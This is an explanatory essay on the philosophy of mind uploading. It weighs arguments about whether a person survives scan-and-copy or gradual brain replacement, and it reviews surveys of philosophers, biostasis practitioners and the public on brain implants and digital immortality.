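In one telling, a machine swaps the memories and characters of two men, A and B. Before the swap, an experimenter says he will torture one of the two resulting people and give the other $100,000, and he asks A to choose selfishly who gets what. It seems sensible for A to choose the money for the man with B's body, who will remember making the choice and be glad of it. So it looks as though A and B have swapped bodies.

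Williams then told the story from the other side. Someone says he will torture you tomorrow, and you are terrified. He adds that he will first erase your memories, which is no comfort. He will then give you a different character and false memories copied from another living person. That is no comfort either, because people can feel agonising pain while completely confused about who they are. The same thing happens to A's old body in the first version, where A seemed to have escaped.

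In the frightening version, Williams left out the other man and used "you" throughout. He tentatively advised A to protect his old body, but admitted that this would be a risk.

An uploading clinic could likewise describe its procedure to Ann in two ways. It could say, "Tomorrow you will wake up in a machine, free of pain," or it could say that technicians will slice up her brain tomorrow and then start a program that has her memories. The first description assumes that the program will be Ann, and the second encourages her to assume that it won't be. If her willingness to sign depends on which description she read, she doesn't yet have a reason to upload or to refuse.

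### Arguments for and against surviving the scan

Chalmers tries to make less depend on the telling by setting out the steps on each side. His pessimistic argument begins with the harmless scan:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So Dave does not survive a scan that destroys his brain.

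Cerullo would reject the first step. Nozick would reject the second, because destroying the brain removes DigiDave's competitor. Chalmers thinks an optimist does best to treat the harmless scan as a case of splitting, in which Dave survives as both men even if he is identical to neither.

His optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement. Suppose Dave could survive having his brain replaced over several months. It is hard to see why he would die if surgeons did the same thing in hours, minutes, or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this process, so perhaps he would survive that too.

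A pessimist can answer that the stages in between keep Dave alive. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, it is natural to say that the old ship is still there, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. The appeal to speed is also weaker than it looks. A woman who can cross a city in an hour on foot can cross it in ten minutes by car, or in one minute in a faster vehicle, but it doesn't follow that she would have crossed it if she vanished on one side and a copy of her appeared on the other.

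In their chapter in Blackford and Broderick's collection, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both kinds of uploading. They argue that Dave would have to stop existing in his skull and start again inside a computer somewhere else, and that material things cannot have such gaps in their existence. Olson agrees that Dave would not survive, but says he cannot understand their argument against such gaps.

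Gaps may be less of a problem than Corabi and Schneider suggest. If someone takes a bicycle apart, posts the parts to Spain and reassembles them there, it is the same bicycle, even if no bicycle existed while the parts were in the post. But it is the same bicycle because it has the same parts, and an upload contains none of the old parts. The example suggests that Corabi and Schneider may be right about scan-and-copy, but for Olson's reason rather than their own.

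Chalmers finds the question very puzzling. His instincts favour the optimists, but he says he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. That seems reasonable. The optimistic argument shows that it is hard to say exactly where survival would stop, but the same is true of many real differences. The pessimistic argument has a premise that most people find obvious until they see what it implies.

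### What Ann should ask the clinic

The theories disagree about more than whether Ann should go. They also disagree about what she should ask the clinic to do.

| If Ann accepts | Brain destroyed, one upload | Brain intact, one upload | Brain destroyed, two uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biological view | She dies | She stays in her body | She dies |
| Continuity without branching | She is the upload | She ceases to exist | She ceases to exist |
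| Nozick's closest continuer | She is the upload | She stays in her body | She ceases to exist if they tie |
| Cerullo's branching identity | She is the upload | She continues as both | She continues as both |
| Parfit's view | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues twice |

Suppose Ann is ill and will die on Thursday, and a clinic can scan her on Monday to make an upload. If Olson is right, she should refuse a scan that destroys her brain, because she would lose three days of life and gain nothing. She might still accept a harmless scan to leave an upload for her family. On the simplest reading of Nozick, she should avoid a harmless scan, because it would leave her in her body to die on Thursday, while a destructive scan would let her live on as the upload. She should also make the clinic promise not to start a second upload. A follower of Parfit would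 care much less about which scan was used, as long as the upload was accurate.

If Ann accepts branching identity, she needs to know what will happen to spare copies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some supporters of branching identity hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting one is a death. Others think people consist mainly of their memories, so a clinic might sometimes delete a branch without killing anyone if the memories continue elsewhere.

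People who sign up for cryonics, a form of biostasis (preservation for later revival), already face a version of this decision because, as Chalmers points out, they can leave instructions about how to be revived. A believer in relation R could tell a future laboratory to scan her brain as soon as it can make a working upload. Someone who agrees with Olson should tell the laboratory to leave the brain alone until doctors can repair it, however long that takes.

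She might also leave room for discoveries about identity. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people might reasonably have said that if several men could have fathered a child, the father was the one who accepted the role. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people, though not all, now care about. Kent suggests that a future science of consciousness might likewise reveal a fact about identity that nobody can currently imagine. It might even show that a person's identity, like an unknown quantum state, cannot be copied.

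This is only a possibility, and Kent accepts that Parfit may be right that we currently have no good reason to look beyond psychological continuity. It still gives a healthy person another reason to wait, but Ann can't wait past Thursday.

### What philosophers and biostasis practitioners believe

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. One item, as PhilPapers' *Survey questions* words it, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" It was optional for most participants, and about 1,000 answered. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report how many accepted or leaned towards each option, and give figures for a similar question about a teletransporter that uses new matter:

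| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

Philosophers were about twice as likely to call uploading death as to call it survival, and they were more pessimistic about it than about Parfit's teletransporter. Doubts about machine minds probably explain some of the difference, because the teletransporter produces a living brain. In the same survey, 67% said that there is no understanding in Searle's Chinese room. Different groups answered the uploading and teletransporter questions, so the comparison between them is rough.

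Philosophers' answers about survival follow only partly from their theories of personal identity. About 44% of those who answered a question on personal identity favoured a psychological view, far more than the 27.5% who thought that people would survive uploading. The earlier 2009 PhilPapers survey shows a similar gap for the teletransporter. Chalmers reports that 67% of philosophers who favoured a psychological view chose survival and 22% chose death, compared with 12% and 70% of those who favoured a biological view.

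The uploading item is also ambiguous, because "replaced" could mean scan-and-copy or a gradual process, and respondents may have pictured different things. The item does not cover whether survival matters, so a follower of Parfit could choose "death" and still be happy to upload. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, since they think it is unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth.

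People who work in biostasis are much more optimistic. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues sent 46 of them a questionnaire asking what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", if done as well as possible, and 22 completed it. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would revive them and let their experience continue, and three leaned that way (73% in total). Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, and one leaned that way (23% in total). One was unsure.

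Even if these 22 respondents had been a random sample, the true share in favour could easily be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. But McKenzie and colleagues recruited them from a conference and through personal contacts, and warn that people in the field are likely to be optimistic about it. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves were told to answer as if they were someone they knew who had signed up. McKenzie and colleagues also mention a survey of cryonicists in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

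The philosophers chose between "survival" and "death" for an unnamed person whose brain no longer existed, while the practitioners considered a "revival option" for themselves. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between the philosophers' 27.5% and the practitioners' 73%, but the choice of participants probably explains more.

One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation would keep the original's opinion of uploading, so an enthusiast's upload would be pleased with the result. The upload of someone who had doubts but went ahead anyway would be distressed to find itself running on a computer, unless that person had accepted the idea beforehand.

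## Whether replacing the brain bit by bit avoids the problem

Someone who fears that a scan would only make a copy of her may feel better about a procedure that keeps her awake and never starts a second mind. Hans Moravec imagined one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes it step by step. Suppose the patient is Ann.

1. A robot surgeon numbs Ann's skull, opens it and rests a hand on the surface of her brain while she is fully awake. The hand bristles with microscopic instruments, and a cable runs from it to a computer beside her.
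2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres of brain and pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer.
3. The computer runs the program on the same inputs that the living tissue is receiving. Ann and the surgeon compare the outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they almost match.
4. Ann gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of her brain. She presses and releases it several times, and should notice no difference.
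5. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still receives signals and reacts to them, but its output no longer goes anywhere, so the surgeon cuts it out and sucks it away.
6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre deeper and starts on the next layer.

By the end, Ann's skull is empty, but she has not lost her train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and her old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of silence and darkness, she opens her eyes in a new body.

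In a slower version, tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches to a single neuron. The robot learns to imitate its neuron, takes over the neuron's job and moves on to another. This could go on for years while Ann went to work as usual. The robots would still have to work quickly, because a brain has about 86 billion neurons and replacing one a second would take roughly 2,700 years. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that a robot team would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days.

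Intuitively, Ann seems to survive. Neurons die all the time, so if replacing one could kill her, she may already have died many times without anybody noticing. Her stream of thought never stops, so there is no moment when someone else could have taken her place. And no original Ann is left afterwards to say that she is still here. Chalmers, who would hesitate to undergo a scan that destroyed his brain, is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

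This case mixes two separate claims, that consciousness continues and that the same person continues. Proving that the final machine is conscious would not show that it is Ann, because a perfect copy could be conscious and still be someone else. But if the machine is not conscious, Ann has little reason to care whether it counts as her.

### Whether experience would last

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that experience would last. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. He assumes that they would disappear, and then tries to show that this has consequences nobody should believe:

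1. Suppose that a silicon machine organised exactly like a person's brain would have no experiences.
2. There could then be a series of brains between the person and the machine, each with one more neuron swapped for a chip that does the same job. Everyone in the series behaves in the same way, because the organisation never changes.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
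4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. A single neuron could then switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. It is also very unlikely to fade. Somebody in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would be at a basketball game, seeing a tepid pink and sincerely describing bright red shirts. Joe would be sane, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
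6. So the supposition is probably false, and the machine would be conscious.

John Searle, whose Chinese room inspired Agar's wager, thought that a patient might notice his consciousness fading and be unable to report it. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips.

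That reply seems right, so an opponent does better to accept that Joe is mistaken. Some blind patients do insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is damaged, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to examine his own experience is failing badly, and that Chalmers begs the question by calling it healthy just because its organisation is unchanged. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) thinks Block has found a real gap, though perhaps a repairable one.

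Mogensen himself answers that there may be no fact about whether Joe is conscious, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In that case, Joe would not be seeing pink and calling it red. On this view, an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and as chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the pattern still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen admits that his assumptions are controversial, and it is hard to imagine that there could be no fact about whether Joe's head hurts. But his answer gives people who think consciousness needs living tissue a consistent way to resist Chalmers's argument.

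One version of integrated information theory, a scientific theory discussed in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also implies that experience would fade. The theory measures consciousness by how far a system's physical parts work as a single whole. On this version, the measure falls as digital neurons replace living ones and is negligible by the end. A supporter of the theory who had the operation would still insist that he was conscious. To resolve the conflict, he could, for example, withdraw that claim or give up his opposition to functionalism, and he would presumably find the second much easier.

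Even if experience lasted, it might change, so that red came to look the way blue used to. Chalmers has a second argument against this, which relies on a switch much like Ann's button. If a chip produced blue where her neurons had produced red, she could flick the colour back and forth and never notice, which he finds absurd. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the front of the brain is in exactly the same state either way.

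### Schneider's chip test

Chalmers's argument covers only chips that do exactly what neurons do, and Susan Schneider thinks we probably shouldn't expect such chips. Schneider (2016) writes that real ones might be faster than the tissue they replace, or might be poor copies of it. She also suspects that silicon may be the wrong material, because its chemical differences from carbon matter for life and so might matter for consciousness too (*Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*). These chemical differences are a fairly weak reason for caution, since nobody has shown that experience depends on the same chemistry as life.

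Schneider proposes an experiment to test whether a chip can support conscious experience. Surgeons would use a chip to replace a part of an awake patient's brain that is responsible for some aspect of consciousness, such as part of the visual field. If something disappears from her experience, she will probably notice and say so, and engineers can then try to build a better chip. If they fail for years, perhaps the chip's material cannot support experience. If nothing disappears, the material has passed the test, although an AI built from it might still lack the right organisation to be conscious.

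A chip could pass the test just by doing its job well. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* illustrates this with a simplified brain in which one part monitors the others. To find out whether Ann is thirsty, that part queries the region that handles thirst and gets a signal back. If a chip replaces that region and sends the same signal, Ann will honestly report that she feels thirsty, whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst. So anyone who distrusts what a patient says after their whole brain has been replaced has much the same reason to distrust a patient who has had only part of it replaced.

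A failure would be hard to interpret as well. If Ann reports a blank patch in her vision, the chip must have changed some signal to the rest of her brain, so it was not doing everything the neurons did. The fault might lie in the chip's design rather than the silicon. Repeated failures by good engineers would support Schneider's suspicion, but a successful test would do little to remove it.

Schneider considered a "sham" chip that makes people think they are having experiences they lack. She expects building one would take a deliberate, expensive effort, so people would know about it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who published her remarks on his blog, was not sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. If silicon cannot support experience, an engineer who faithfully copied the neurons' signals would make a sham chip by accident.

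Going slowly may not help the patient notice a loss, either. Reviewing *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in 1990, the physicist Roger Penrose suggested that a volunteer might not notice losing one small part of his brain. Each further loss might be even harder to notice, because less of him would remain to notice it. Chalmers's argument is still the better guide if the chips are perfect substitutes. But a clinic could not prove that its chips supported experience by pointing to satisfied patients.

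### Whether small steps keep Ann alive

Suppose the chips do support experience, and surgeons replace 1% of Ann's brain each month. It seems natural to say she is the same person after one month, and still the same person after two. If no month's work turns her into somebody else, the person after 100 months is Ann.

Reasoning of this kind has a bad record, because each step can look harmless while the conclusion is false. If you take one grain of sand from a heap, you still have a heap, but if you keep going you end up with a single grain. Philosophers call this a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap.

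Derek Parfit's version is about people. It draws partly on his Physical Spectrum, a range of cases in which a future person has anywhere from all to none of Parfit's cells, and exact duplicates of the rest (Parfit, 1987). Everyone in this range has Parfit's mind. In the combined spectrum, mind and body change together. The person at the far end has the body and mind of the film star Greta Garbo, and nothing of Parfit is left (Pomona College, *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023*, 2023).

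Parfit would survive the loss of a few cells and memories, but the woman at the far end of the range is not Parfit, so small changes can add up to the end of a person. He thought the question "Is it me?" is empty in the middle of the range, because someone who knew which cells and memories remained would already know everything there was to know. He did not conclude that one particular cell determines whether the person is still Parfit.

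Unlike Parfit's, Ann's memories and character are still there at the end, so the combined spectrum does not show that she dies. It does show that the smallness of the steps is not enough reason to think she survives. If she thinks that psychological continuity makes her who she is, she has another reason, but it applies equally to a scan. If she thinks that she is a living animal, then replacing her brain in small steps still kills her, only more slowly.

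To the objection that the operation kills Ann slowly, Chalmers replies that the body also replaces its own matter over the years, so perhaps that is slowly killing everybody too. But the comparison is loose, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. The body mainly replaces the molecules inside them, and it builds the new ones into living tissue by its own efforts. For Olson, that is how an animal stays alive. In Moravec's story, the surgeon does something quite different, and the animal plainly dies on the table.

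### If somebody keeps the old parts

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined carpenters replacing every plank of a ship while somebody saved the old planks and put them back together. The result would be two ships, one that had existed throughout the repairs and one made of the original wood.

Moravec's surgeon throws away the old tissue, but a technician could instead save it, keep the neurons alive and reconnect them as they were, in a new body. There would then be two women, one with chips and an unbroken train of thought and the other with all of Ann's original brain. If identity depends on having the same parts, as it did for the bicycle posted to Spain, the second woman has the better claim to be Ann.

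So the operation leaves no rival only because nobody reassembles the removed pieces of Ann's brain. If her survival depended on that, a technician could end her life by rebuilding her old brain in another room. Wiley and Koene make the related point that engineers could in principle replace a brain without destroying the original. The possibility of a rival is therefore not a problem only for scan-and-copy.

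The rebuilt brain is a more serious rival after a fast operation than after a slow one. If the work took an afternoon, the rebuilt brain could wake up remembering that morning. If it took ten years, some of the saved neurons would have their connections from when Ann was 40 and others from when she was 50, and the rebuilt brain might not work at all. The woman with the chips could also say that her brain never stopped working, while the rebuilt one spent time in pieces. That favours her only if unbroken activity matters more than original material, which is what the two women would be arguing about. Supporters of branching identity would say that both women are Ann.

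### From ten years to one second

Wiley and Koene think it is a mistake to trust gradual replacement but fear scan-and-copy. They argue that either both preserve the person or neither does, because one can be turned into the other by degrees. On their view, if Ann would survive a replacement lasting ten years, and the clinic kept shortening the procedure, there would be no point at which her survival could plausibly stop.

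| Length of procedure | Neurons replaced each second | Share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 270 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 1 in 86 million |
| 1 day | 1 million | 1 in 860,000 |
| 1 hour | 24 million | 1 in 36,000 |
| 1 minute | 1.4 billion | 1 in 600 |
| 1 second | 86 billion | 1 in 10 |

It would be very odd if Ann survived a 61-minute procedure but died in a 60-minute one. Saying that her survival gradually decreases as the procedure gets faster doesn't help either. Wiley and Koene assume that every version produces the same artificial brain, atom for atom, so one brain would have to contain 80% of Ann and 20% of a new person, while an identical one contained half of each. They conclude that replacing every neuron at once is as good, or as bad, as replacing them over ten years.

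An instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in where the new brain is. But even the gentlest procedure moves each neuron's function by 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre, because a chip cannot sit in exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces. Added up over the whole brain, these movements come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why, if Ann can survive that, a move of a few metres across an operating room should kill her.

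They believe that she survives in every case. But someone who is certain that scan-and-copy is death could use the same argument equally well to reject gradual replacement.

Wiley and Koene deny that their argument is another sorites paradox. They say everybody agrees that a heap differs from a grain, whereas people disagree about whether the slow procedure and the scan differ at all. That is true, so the sorites paradox does not refute their argument. But Parfit's combined spectrum shows that a real difference can be spread over steps too small to notice, so the lack of an obvious cut-off is weak evidence that the two procedures do not differ.

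The total distance is also a weak argument. If a billion people each take a one-centimetre step to the left, they cover 10,000 kilometres in total, but each person has barely moved. And although the finished brains are exactly alike, they have different histories. A forged banknote that matched a real one atom for atom would still be a forgery, because it did not come from the mint. Whether a brain is Ann's might similarly depend on how it came about.

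The best reply to Wiley and Koene starts from that history. Chalmers suggests that a pessimist about instant uploading should say that the intermediate systems preserve the person's identity. In the slow procedure, each chip joins a working brain. It exchanges signals with the living neurons around it and helps to produce Ann's next thought before those neurons are replaced. At every moment, nearly all the parts doing her thinking were already doing it a moment earlier. In scan-and-copy, no new part works alongside an old one. The old brain affects the new one only through a record, which could be stored for a century before it is used.

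This also suggests where the change might come. Neurons take a few thousandths of a second to signal to each other. In the one-second procedure, a chip installed halfway through would have half a second to exchange signals with the last living neurons, so there would still be a little overlap. The overlap disappears only when the robots replace the whole brain faster than its parts can communicate. Wiley and Koene suspect that people draw the line wherever distances start to look large to a human being. This boundary is blurred but not arbitrary, because it depends on how fast the brain's parts communicate rather than on human size.

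If overlap is what matters, staying awake matters less than it seems to. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and people still consider the patient who wakes up to be the same person. So an interruption in the stream of thought does not seem to be fatal when the brain remains.

None of this proves that overlap matters, and a follower of Parfit, who is content with psychological continuity from any reliable cause, would say it doesn't. But gradual replacement keeps everything a scan keeps and adds the overlap. If both procedures worked equally well, Ann's survival would give her no reason to choose the scan. Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest kind, and he seems to be right.

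### Adding to the brain without removing any of it

Kurzweil's plan to leave the brain in place and connect it to more machinery avoids most of this problem at first. If all of Ann's neurons keep working, her existing experience does not depend on whether chips can support experience. If chips can't, she has gained a very capable tool and is otherwise unchanged.

Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* recommends great care before adding even one chip, in case it affects consciousness. That is good advice for a chip that overrides neurons, but less persuasive for one that only sends them extra signals, as the eyes and ears do. The risk depends on whether the old tissue still does its work, and leaving it in the skull does not guarantee that. When Ann first pressed Moravec's button, a program was already standing in for part of her brain, although the surgeon had not yet removed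 any cells.

The problem also returns when the brain wears out. Suppose the added machinery grows until it does 99.9% of Ann's thinking, and her brain dies when she is 95. If the machinery was conscious and had become part of her, she has lost a thousandth of her mind, far less than many people lose in a stroke. If it was only a tool, she has died, even though the tool is still running. On Olson's view she has died either way, because she was a human animal and that animal is dead.

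By then the machinery would at least have worked alongside her neurons for decades. If it held her memories and attachments as well as doing calculations for her, the case for calling it her would be much stronger than for a copy made from a scan the day before.

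## What people say they would choose

Bill Hibbard predicted that most people would eventually want long life and greater intelligence enough to move into machines. So far, most people tell pollsters they wouldn't even want an implanted chip. But Hibbard was predicting what people would want once the technology existed, so these polls don't refute him. The polls are also hard to interpret, because a change of wording can double the number of people who say yes.

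### Chips for healthy people

The most useful survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, which covers 10,260 US adults. In it, 20% said they would want a computer chip implant that let them process information better, and 78% said they would not. Fifty-six percent thought widespread use of the implants would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good, and the rest were unsure. Only 24% expected the implants to improve people's decisions.

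Pew also asked about a chip that would let people search the internet by thought, which is close to Ray Kurzweil's plan to connect brains to the cloud. It found 25% in favour, 42% opposed and 31% unsure.

About 59% of Pew's respondents said that widespread use of the chip would be more acceptable if people could turn its effects on and off. Pew didn't ask whether they would consider having such an implant themselves, and someone could find its use more acceptable but still not want one. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, nevertheless took the result to mean that six in ten Americans would consider having an implant if it had an off switch.

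Pew had asked Americans a similar question in March 2016, in a survey with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to UPI (2016). About two-thirds said they would not want a chip, and Pew Research Center found that 28% were very worried and 41% somewhat worried about healthy people using one. Refusals seem to have risen from about 66% to 78%, but opinion may not have changed at all, because the 2016 question described a "much improved" ability to concentrate and process information, a larger benefit than the later question offered.

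Opinion also varies widely between countries. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a February 2024 YouGov poll of 500 to 2,002 people in each of 17 markets. It asked whether people would consider a brain chip if one went on sale. Overall, 20% said yes, and no market came close to a majority. The figure was 11% in both the United States and Britain, 20% in Italy and Poland, 35% in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38% in India. Part of this spread comes from the samples, because YouGov polled only urban Indians and only Indonesians who were online.

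Fewer Americans said yes to YouGov than to Pew, which is odd because YouGov asked whether they would "consider" the chip, a weaker word than Pew's "want". The most likely explanation is that Pew's question gave people a reason to have the chip.

Both polls are getting old. Pew's respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, and YouGov's answered within weeks of Neuralink's first operation on a person. Newer surveys mostly cover other topics. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* reports that 39% of 500 US consumers were interested in devices that sense brain activity from outside the skull to help with sleep, focus or mood, in a poll that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in November 2026. Pew's survey is still the best evidence on whether Americans want an implant to improve their thinking, and YouGov's is the best for comparing countries.

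### The same device as a treatment

People are much keener on implants when they imagine being ill. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 UK adults between December 2023 and March 2024, asking what kind of device they would consider for a range of purposes. People could choose both an implant and a device that needs no surgery. The published percentages are shares of all the answers given, but the table gives shares of the 806 people.

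| Purpose | Would consider an implant | Would not consider any device |
|---|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 7% |
| Dementia | 52% | 10% |
| Better memory or attention | 13% | 45% |
| Depression | 11% | 36% |
| More strength or speed | 11% | 57% |

Most participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies research volunteers, and two-thirds were atheists, so the percentages may not hold for the UK as a whole. The differences between rows are more reliable because the same people answered every question.

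People were no more willing to have an implant to treat depression than to improve their memory, so calling something a treatment isn't enough to make people want surgery. They may have thought that pills or therapy would be enough, or been reluctant to let a machine interfere with their moods.

More than half of the participants would consider a device to improve their memory or attention, as long as it didn't have to be an implant. When asked what would stop them from having an implant, 595 people chose the risks of the operation, 541 chose the cost, and only 246 chose the fear that it might change their personality. If companies such as Merge Labs and Subsense can reach the brain without major surgery, they will remove the most common objection.

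The difference between treatment and enhancement may also matter less as people age. In Pew's survey, 64% favoured using chips to treat age-related mental decline. Suppose a woman of 75 gets an implant that restores the memory she had at 50. A later software update might improve her memory beyond that level without another operation. Nearly everyone who lives long enough loses some memory, so most people could end up with an enhancing implant even though few would have asked for one when healthy.

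### Why Noland Arbaugh said yes

Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. According to Ashlee Vance's profile of him for LIFE magazine, he had never heard of Neuralink when a half-drunk friend phoned and told him to sign up for the trial.

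He was hesitant at first, but the prospect of doing more for himself, including playing video games again, persuaded him. He also hoped the experiment would help other people with disabilities. The surgery did not bother him much, and he worried only about how badly his mother would take it if something went wrong.

This fits the British survey, in which nearly four in five people would consider an implant if they were completely paralysed. But Vance adds that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg as much as anything else about the implant, so his motives were not purely medical. A healthy person might share that enthusiasm, but would have much less to gain from a device that moves a cursor. The first volunteers are also unlikely to be typical of later ones.

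### Living forever in a computer

Surveys usually present uploading as a way to live forever. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans that a consultancy and a venture capital firm released in June 2023. Among people in households earning more than $250,000 a year, 41% said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19% in households earning less than $50,000.

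Richer people were also about twice as likely to say they would take risky medicines or edit their future children's genes. They may be more used to the idea of paying for new treatments, or more confident that treatments will work for them. If the pattern holds when uploading is for sale, the first upgraded minds will mostly be people who already had money and influence.

In British surveys, the share of people who want to live forever varies with the terms offered. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports a YouGov survey of 5,153 UK adults from May and June 2021, in which 19% wanted to live forever if scientists could arrange it and 60% did not. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* asked people to imagine that their body would stay at whatever age they liked best and that they would keep their mental abilities. On those terms, 41% of Britons wanted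 to live forever and 42% did not.

| What the question offered | Yes |
|---|---|
| Living forever, if scientists could engineer it (Waite and Spencer) | 19% |
| Living forever at the age you choose, with your mind intact (YouGov) | 41% |
| Being frozen after death and revived centuries later (Waite and Spencer) | 13% |
| Downloading your brain to live forever, lower-income Americans (Mikhail) | 19% |
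| Downloading your brain to live forever, higher-income Americans (Mikhail) | 41% |

People who hear only "live forever" probably imagine being very old for a very long time. But in a 2018 YouGov poll, only 17% wanted to live forever even if guaranteed good health, which complicates this explanation. However, the poll asked people how long they would like to live, so someone who wanted 200 years could say so, while a yes-or-no question would push that person towards "forever".

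Americans also seem to care more about health than length of life. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 64% of 1,000 US adults would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. Only a third would give up alcohol forever to gain ten healthy years, and nearly a fifth would give up nothing on the survey's list. This suggests that Nick Bostrom, who relied on an older survey with different questions, may have overestimated what people will sacrifice for extra years.

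The American question about downloading brains is also flawed because it states that the procedure will let people live forever. Philosophers dispute this, and most of those who took a position said uploading is death. Someone can therefore answer yes because she would like to survive in a computer, even if she would not let a clinic destroy her brain for only a chance of surviving.

### What people want from an upload

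*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that tells the stories of two fictional people whose minds were uploaded, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Visitors spent an average of 71 minutes on the site, answering questions as they went. Angela Thornton recruited the 128 participants through Prolific, in February 2023 and again between November 2023 and February 2024.

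When she asked whether they would upload if their body was dying, 38% said yes, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in her 2020 survey. Both surveys asked about a dying body and neither asked the same people what they would do in good health, so the results don't show whether facing death makes people more willing. The two groups were small and made up of different people, so the increase could be chance. The film clips may also have influenced the later group, and no comparison group answered without seeing them.

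Participants chose and ranked the three most appealing features of uploading from a list of thirteen. Each first choice scored three points, each second choice two and each third choice one. Being there for loved ones after death scored highest with 165 points, compared with 98 for greater happiness, 81 for freedom from physical pain and only 32 for better cognitive abilities.

These participants mostly wanted to stay with their families and feel well, which doesn't fit Hibbard's expectation that people would want longer life and greater intelligence together. They might accept extra intelligence if it came with the upload, but few would upload to get it. An upload with ordinary human intelligence would give them most of what they asked for and be much less dangerous to everyone else.

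Many respondents were unsure they would survive uploading. Most were noticeably concerned that the upload would not be them, and only a minority saw it as a direct continuation of their old self. The most common answer was that it would be a new chapter in their life, which leaves open whether the upload would be the same person. Most wanted to survive only as the original, but 28% would also accept surviving as a copy.

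Offered a choice, 41% of respondents preferred a fixed life extension whose length they could decide, a little over a third preferred to live forever, and about a quarter wanted neither. Several feared boredom, loneliness or having no way to die. Respondents' greatest worry about uploading was mental abuse or torture, a danger Nicholas Agar leaves out of his wager.

### Who approves of other people uploading

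Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), asked 1,007 people on Prolific to rate their moral approval of a scientist in a story, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scientist injects tiny robots to upload himself by gradual replacement. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer.

The average rating was 4.6 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.2 among those who were unsure, and 3.9 among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife. Approval was also lower among people who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things, although this feeling accounted for less than 4% of the variation in answers.

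The differences are small, and even the believers were close to the middle of the scale. The study also cannot show that belief in a soul *causes* disapproval. Participants answered the question about the afterlife after reading the story, which might have affected their answers. People can also approve of something without wanting to do it themselves.

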